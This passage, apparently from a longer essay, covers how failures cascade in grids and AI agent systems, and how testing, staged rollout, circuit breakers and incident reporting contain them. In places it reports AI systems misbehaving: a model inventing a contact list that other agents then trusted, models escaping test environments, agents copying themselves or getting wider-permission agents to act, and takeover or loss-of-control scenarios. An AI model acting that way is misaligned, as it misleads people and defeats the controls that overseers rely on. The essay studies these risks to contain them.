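Suppose a utility loses $1 million in each of nine years and $100 million in the tenth. Its average annual loss is $1 million until the tenth year, when it jumps to $10.9 million. With a heavy tail, such jumps keep happening however long the record is. If α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite mean. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but estimates of it converge very slowly.

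Real losses have an upper limit, so Ahmad and Dobson assumed that the worst possible case was a total blackout lasting a month. Even then, the typical error in estimating the mean cost of a large blackout was 66% to 170% of the mean. A different assumption about the shape of the tail gave 13% to 153%. Averaging the logarithms of the costs reduced the error to 3% to 9%, but that average describes a typical order of magnitude, not the expected loss. To estimate the mean as precisely, four of the five utilities would need at least a hundred times as many events, which would take 600 years or more.

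The worst case so far is also a poor guide. With α at 1, a blackout that breaks the record has a 50% chance of being more than twice as large as the old record and a 10% chance of being more than ten times as large. These odds are the same whatever the size of the old record, until blackouts approach the size of the whole grid. According to *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of data, the largest possible blackout is unlikely to have happened already.

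All these calculations assume that the network stays the same. Weron and Simonsen found 29 blackouts a year in their data up to 1998 and about 53 a year over the next four years, but could not tell whether deregulation, different reporting or chance explained the rise. AI deployments change much faster than grids, as companies replace models and connect more agents. Because the average cascade grows so steeply as R approaches 1, last year's average, even if accurate, may not apply to this year's system.

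*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that the amount of work AI agents set off in one another has a heavy tail, which ends where the agents reach limits on how much text they can process. The paper measures effort, not failures, so it doesn't show how large an AI accident could be. It does suggest that such limits can cap a runaway chain of activity, and that raising them would allow larger chains.

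### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some harms may leave a society weaker, unlike a blackout, after which the grid usually works again. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to human extinction or irreversible collapse. The decisive route is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In the accumulative route, many smaller AI harms weaken institutions over years until a modest shock triggers the collapse.

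The harms in this account also reinforce each other. For example, people may resist government surveillance, which leads the government to increase it. Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. In this scenario, fabricated material has also made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

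Whether such harms add up depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and unrepaired damage lowers this limit by 5 a year. It can absorb a shock of 40 after twelve years but not after thirteen. If people repair the damage as fast as it occurs, the limit never falls.

Kasirzadeh leaves the task of locating the critical thresholds to other work. Until someone locates them, the hypothesis will be hard to test, because almost any bad trend could count as accumulation. It is still a useful correction to the assumption that a harm too small to cause a catastrophe by itself can't contribute to one.

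### A route for each step

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that anyone who claims a local AI failure could become a global catastrophe should identify the event that starts it and the dependencies that spread it. They should also explain why the barriers fail and why people can't recover afterwards. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that a fault could disable many hospitals, for instance, does not show that they would stay disabled.

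They treat the gradual loss of human control separately, because it needs no starting incident. People could hand over decisions little by little until they had no realistic way to take them back. The total probability of a permanent catastrophe therefore has two parts:

P(permanent catastrophe) = P(C)·(1 − Q) + P(permanent catastrophe without C),

where C is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss if C happens.

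Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate these quantities, but invented numbers show why Q matters. If C has a probability of 1% and Q is 95%, the first part is 0.05%. If Q falls to 50%, the first part rises to 0.5%, even though disasters are no more frequent.

The two papers are compatible, since the slow damage Kasirzadeh describes could lower Q long before any disaster happens. Local failures that spread are already familiar, so the 2040 scenario most needs evidence that the ability to recover would be lost.

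### Why known cascades ended

Extrapolating from blackouts to the end of civilisation is very hard to justify, partly because a large blackout need not last long. In Weron and Simonsen's data, restoring power took 14 to 16 hours on average and about two weeks at most. Nesti and colleagues cite evidence that the tail of the distribution falls much faster for duration than for size. The well-documented technical cascades also ended within hours or days.

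These cascades ended because the failure left enough people and equipment working, such as the neighbouring power grids in 2003 and AWS's engineers in 2025. Recovery generally requires skilled people, spare parts and systems that the fault has not reached. Greater dependence on AI could reduce all three, though probably not equally.

Of the resources needed to recover from a cascade, skilled staff seem the most likely to run short. Staff who rarely do a job by hand lose practice, and a company may stop employing them once AI does the work. Suppose 10,000 computers each need 15 minutes of manual repair. With 100 technicians on duty at all times, the repairs would take 25 hours, but with ten they would take more than ten days. Many organisations could cope with an outage of one day but not ten.

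When a model fails, there are fewer unaffected systems to switch to if the alternatives use the same model. Engineers who rely on that model to diagnose faults may also struggle to make repairs.

Spare parts are probably the least exposed to an AI outage. An electrical transformer in a warehouse still works during an outage, although the software used to locate it and arrange delivery may not. AI models are easier to replace than electrical transformers because developers can keep copies of old versions. OpenAI, for example, went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when it withdrew one that was too flattering.

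Sienicki and Sienicki add coordination to the list. A society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to send them where they are needed, for example because communications have failed or emergency instructions are unreliable. Their argument identifies what would have to change before the past became a poor guide to how long a cascade could last, but it is not based on data and does not show that AI has already weakened recovery anywhere.

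### Effects too distant to foresee

If small acts can have enormous consequences, it is unclear how anyone can choose between acts by their consequences. The philosopher James Lenman used this problem, known as cluelessness, to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which probably affects which children some of them conceive, and therefore everything those children go on to do. Such effects don't fade over time, and we can't expect them to cancel out in practice. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total still grows with the square root of n.

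Greaves replies that people can still act on expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, leaving the foreseeable benefit of helping. Lorenz's remark that a butterfly could just as well prevent a tornado has the same symmetry.

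Lenman rejects the principle behind this reply, that we should give two possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours either. An unrestricted version of the principle does lead to contradictions. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be a half (red or not red) or a tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves answers that a restricted version can still be right, and that it clearly applies to mirror-image stories.

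Greaves finds other cases much harder. Bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, but they may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

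If the distinction holds, a rounding difference in a chatbot's answer resembles helping the old lady, because nobody has reason to expect its distant effects to be good rather than bad. Putting AI in charge of a power grid is more like distributing bednets. AI control might prevent many small failures but leave fewer people able to repair a large one, and there is no agreed way to weigh these effects. A few years with fewer blackouts would not show that AI control was better overall, because the rare large failures might matter most.

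## Testing for cascades and containing them

An operator can make a failure less likely to spread without foreseeing all its distant effects. But a measure that works against one mechanism may do nothing against another. For example, a limit on retries can stop an overload from sustaining itself, but it is useless against a bad update that every machine has already installed.

### Perturbation testing

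The simplest way to test for sensitive dependence is to rerun a case with changes that should not matter, such as new wording, and count how often the decision changes. The tester first reruns the case unaltered to measure ordinary noise. If 2% of decisions change on an exact repeat and 7% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for about 5 percentage points. With an agent, it is better to compare the final state of the system it worked on, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does, because two runs can take different steps to reach the same correct result, such as a booking.

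The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to run such a test. In some versions, the answer should change in a predictable way, so if the tester swaps the buyer and the seller in a sentence, the model should swap them too. Cho and Ruberto (2026), in *LLMORPH*, applied 36 rules of this kind to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports an average failure rate of 18%, and up to 80% for individual rules. However, a manual check of 937 apparent failures found that only about 62% were real, partly because a misspelling or paraphrase can change the meaning. If that share holds for all the apparent failures, the true average failure rate is closer to 11%.

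A clean result is weak evidence about rare failures. If none of 300 decisions changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a system that makes a million decisions a day, that would be 10,000 changed decisions. The test also covers only the variations somebody thought of. When it does find a problem, engineers can adjust the prompt or filter the output, but the cause may lie in the model's weights, which most customers can't change.

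### Fault injection

Fault injection is a more direct test for cascades. Engineers deliberately break part of a system and watch whether the damage spreads. Netflix made the practice well known by doing this to its own live service. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that fault injection suits groups of agents because many of their communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

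Several research tools now test AI systems by deliberately introducing faults. *MA-Mesh* (2026) can stop agents abruptly, alter their prompts and corrupt the messages between them, separately or all at once. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a message from a planning agent to a coding agent and mark the delay in the log, so that testers can trace its effects. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that connects models to tools. These faults can be permanent, temporary or intermittent, and the paper concludes that larger models do not necessarily tolerate them better.

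Fault injection can also give a rough estimate of the reproduction number, R. Suppose testers plant 50 errors and find that these directly cause 20 more. R is then about 0.4, so each planted error should lead to about 1.7 errors in total, counting itself. With so few errors, though, the true R could be from about 0.2 to 0.6. R may also rise when the system is busy or the company adds agents.

Because an injected fault can start a real cascade, engineers often test an isolated copy of the system first. The copy may lack the traffic or hardware that would expose a fault. It may also be less isolated than they believe, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered during their security tests in 2026.

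### Mapping shared suppliers

Two services that seem independent can pass every test separately and still fail together because they use the same model. A list of shared suppliers can reveal this dependence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking which agents share a model, training data or a style of prompt. The list has to include suppliers' suppliers. If three of a firm's ten services use a model directly and four use it through other companies' software, a failure of that model stops seven services, but only three of those dependencies appear in the firm's own contracts. Suppliers may not disclose which models they use, so these lists often have gaps.

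A firm that knows about a shared dependency can arrange a back-up from another developer. This reduces common-cause failures but may not stop an error from spreading. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude model to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would probably have helped more than adding a model from another developer.

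### Staged rollout

Staged rollout limits how many systems a bad change can reach. Monitoring software checks the first machines to receive the change and reverses it if too many fail. This works only if each stage lasts long enough for the fault to appear.

Suppose a company has a million machines and releases an update to 1% of them, then 10%, then 100%. The update crashes every machine one hour after installation.

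| Pause between stages | Machines with the update at the first crash |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| 45 minutes | 100,000 |
| 2 hours | 10,000 |

With ten-minute pauses, the whole fleet has the update 40 minutes before the first crash. With two-hour pauses, 10,000 machines crash and the other 990,000 never receive the update. With 45-minute pauses, 100,000 machines have the update when the first 10,000 crash. Quickly reversing it can still keep the other 90,000 from crashing, but may not restore the first 10,000 if they can no longer start up.

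Now suppose the update contains a fault that crashes machines only at the December peak in traffic, and the company releases it in July. The first 10,000 machines run normally for two hours, and would do so for two months. The update therefore reaches all million machines, which fail together in December. To catch the fault, the company would have to wait until the peak, which no practical schedule allows. Microsoft's email servers failed similarly in November 2026. A company could keep some machines on the old version for months, but those machines might have to handle everyone's traffic when the others fail.

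Rare faults can also get through a staged rollout. If a fault crashes one machine in 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any machine in a first stage of 10,000 will crash.

Other faults spread only when most of the fleet has changed. For example, a new version of an agent might accept a certain kind of error from its neighbours that the old version rejects. If R is 1.5 when every agent runs the new version, it is about 0.015 when 1% do and 0.15 when 10% do. The errors die out at both early stages, so the new version looks safe, but they multiply at full release. R passes 1 when two thirds of the agents have the new version, so it would be worth adding stages between 10% and 100%.

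### Retry limits and load shedding

Retry limits address metastable failures, in which repeated requests keep a system overloaded. Retries multiply across software layers. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one user request can reach the database 27 times.

A retry budget caps retries at a fixed share of normal traffic. The simulated server described earlier could process 35 requests per step and normally received 30. With a 10% budget, it would receive at most 33, so its queue would shrink by at least two per step instead of growing. However, some requests would fail when another attempt would have succeeded.

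A budget can't help if demand is too high. If 50 new requests arrive per step, the server has to refuse at least 15 of them. Engineers call this load shedding. AWS's recovery in 2025, which relied partly on restricting incoming work, is good evidence that it helps. But refusing a request takes some computing power, and a client that immediately tries again cancels much of the benefit. The software also has to rank requests by importance, or it may refuse an emergency call and accept an advertisement.

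### Circuit breakers and trading halts

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that crosses a limit. In software, it might block calls to a failing service for 30 seconds and then allow one test call. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers on a much larger scale, with mixed results. A five-second pause helped end the Flash Crash of 2010, and American regulators later introduced automatic halts for individual shares and funds whose prices move too far too quickly.

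Those halts caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent share prices down around the world. Many exchange-traded funds hold a basket of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning, safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading in nearly half the underlying shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without current prices for those shares, traders couldn't easily tell what the baskets were worth. Fund prices plunged and set off 1,278 halts.

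Reports differ on what share of the halts involved funds and similar products. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of them to 327 such products, while an official quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* put the share at more than 80%. If there were 327 products, trading in each one stopped three or four times on average.

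Here one safeguard removed information that the rest of the market needed. This loss of information can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and its shares open on a different exchange. The SEC's staff also examined the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016). A survey of fund providers, market makers and exchange officials found a consensus that the rules on halts should change, but not on how.

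China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016, its exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits that day. It reached both again on 7 January, after about 15 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. As the index neared the first limit, investors had a reason to sell before the rule closed the market, and their selling pushed the index towards the second limit. Shares rose the next day without the rule but fell again later in the month, so the rule had not caused all the selling.

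The American limits for the whole market are further apart, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The market reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020. Trading resumed each time, and the fall never reached 13%. This is encouraging, though nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

AI agents that share a limited resource could also rush to use it before a circuit breaker trips. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the trigger conditions secret from participants. This makes it harder for agents to anticipate the cutoff, but also harder for honest users to plan. For a single agent, they suggest limiting how fast it acts and how much it spends in total. Such limits can stop an agent that makes thousands of small mistakes, but they do little to prevent a single command from deleting a database.

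### Checking messages and limiting permissions

Fixed forms can catch missing information when agents pass work to each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, the agent may guess the missing details and buy a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the agent stops and asks because the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty.

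Such checks are most useful early in a task. Reid and colleagues cite work by Barrak on a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. However, a form can't detect a wrong value that looks plausible. Two companies may also use the same box differently, with one treating a "deadline" as the day of dispatch and the other as the day of delivery. Filters that check each claim can catch more errors, but the earlier experiments showed that they also use more computing.

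Limits on what an agent may change reduce the damage when other checks fail. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it. But the agent may persuade another agent with wider permissions to act on its behalf, so the second agent has to check that a person authorised the action. Permissions also need to expire when the task ends. The command an operator uses to stop an agent should also stop any helpers that agent has started.

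Companies often require human approval for risky actions. A person who receives 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each and may soon approve them by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewer catches.

### Safeguards that add danger

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied false nuclear alarms, argued in 2004 that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. He saw three problems with redundancy, the use of extra people or equipment in case the first fails. Extra parts can share a fault or introduce a new one. People may work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

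A safeguard can itself become a threat. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, and one such guard is enough for a theft to succeed. The chance that at least one guard would help is about 1% with ten guards and nearly 5% with 50. Similarly, each AI monitor with access to passwords is another program that an attacker could hijack. Sagan's point about carelessness also applies to the teams of Claude agents that tested their finished program less often than single agents did.

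Spares can still help. In the earlier example of nuclear pumps, the second pump cut the risk of total failure about a hundredfold. The benefit depends on whether the spare is independent and whether people remain as careful as they were without it.

Automatic failover, which moves work from a failed site to a working one, can cause further failures when there is too little spare capacity. If two sites each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other receives 120% and may fail too. Two sites can cover for each other only if both normally run at no more than half capacity. With ten equal sites, each can run at up to 90%, but then the system can survive the loss of only one. Microsoft's email servers passed on overload in this way, even though the company had separated its regions. Software can prevent this by refusing some work once no other site has room for it.

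### Manual fallback and rehearsed recovery

When containment fails, people may have to do the work. If an AI system handles 5,000 cases a day and the remaining staff can handle 400, the organisation needs to decide beforehand which 400 come first. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people even when the AI works, so that staff stay in practice. This slows daily work somewhat but provides a better fallback when people have to take over.

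Rehearsals can show whether a recovery plan works. They might reveal that the repair instructions are on the system that has failed, or that one command can delete both a database and its backups, as happened to PocketOS. Most of the evidence for rehearsals is indirect. For example, AWS recovered slowly in 2025 from a collapse for which it had no established procedure. A rehearsal can't cover a failure that nobody has imagined, but practice at restarting systems in the right order is useful whatever stopped them.

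Restoring an earlier saved state is the quickest repair when the fault is recent. It doesn't help if the saved state contains the fault, and it can't recall goods or data that an agent has already sent to another company.

### A framework for agents in different organisations

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote their framework, published in August 2026, for the country's industry department. It sorts deployments by how much common authority there is over the agents.

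| Setting | Examples of failures | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Errors passed along, false agreement | That organisation |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Price collusion, many agents reacting in unison | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Open internet | One agent posing as many, agents that copy themselves | Each organisation for its own agents; the rest needs collective action |

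Another example in the framework shows why mistakes are harder to reverse across organisations. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to pay more than the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the purchase. Here the seller may already have acted on the agreement, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The framework's remedies are to check the agent's authority again before the final commitment and to allow a cooling-off period.

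For organisations with agreed rules, the framework also suggests joint tests, shared incident reports and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Without a shared log, each organisation sees only its own part of a cascade. The rules can require delays between a decision and the resulting trade, which gives people and other software more time to respond.

On the open internet, no single operator can halt a cascade that passes through many companies' systems. Reid and colleagues note that markets have circuit breakers and software registries can withdraw faulty versions, but nobody has joined these tools into a system that works across platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's agents.

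The framework offers a choice of controls. Much of its evidence comes from experiments and older industries, and the companies its authors consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other by design, so the framework mostly prepares for a future problem. In July, however, OpenAI's agents connected to each other without anyone planning it.

### Legal duties in December 2026

AI incident reports can warn other organisations about a fault and are a step towards the counts needed to estimate how often failures happen. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law followed in January 2026.

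The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines partly by their potential to spread through the companies that build on a model. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

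OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they have changed as a result.

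The definition of a serious incident may also leave out many cascades. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as including "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. On a plain reading, an outage that engineers fully repair within a day might not count unless it also caused another listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, including some that help run infrastructure. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives a two-day limit for reporting the most serious cases. An amendment in force since July 2026 delays many duties for these systems until December 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* indicates that the delay covers the sections that define high-risk systems but not the article on reporting. The reporting duty therefore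 probably has little practical effect until the definitions apply.

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but only California's is in force. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect the same day or later that year. New York will give developers 72 hours to report and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

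Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York will exempt the reports from public records requests. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but other developers can't learn from reports they never see. American aviation partly solves this problem by collecting confidential reports from pilots and others and publishing them without names. Reid and colleagues say that AI still lacks a similar collection of the subtle failures that companies find internally and rarely make public.
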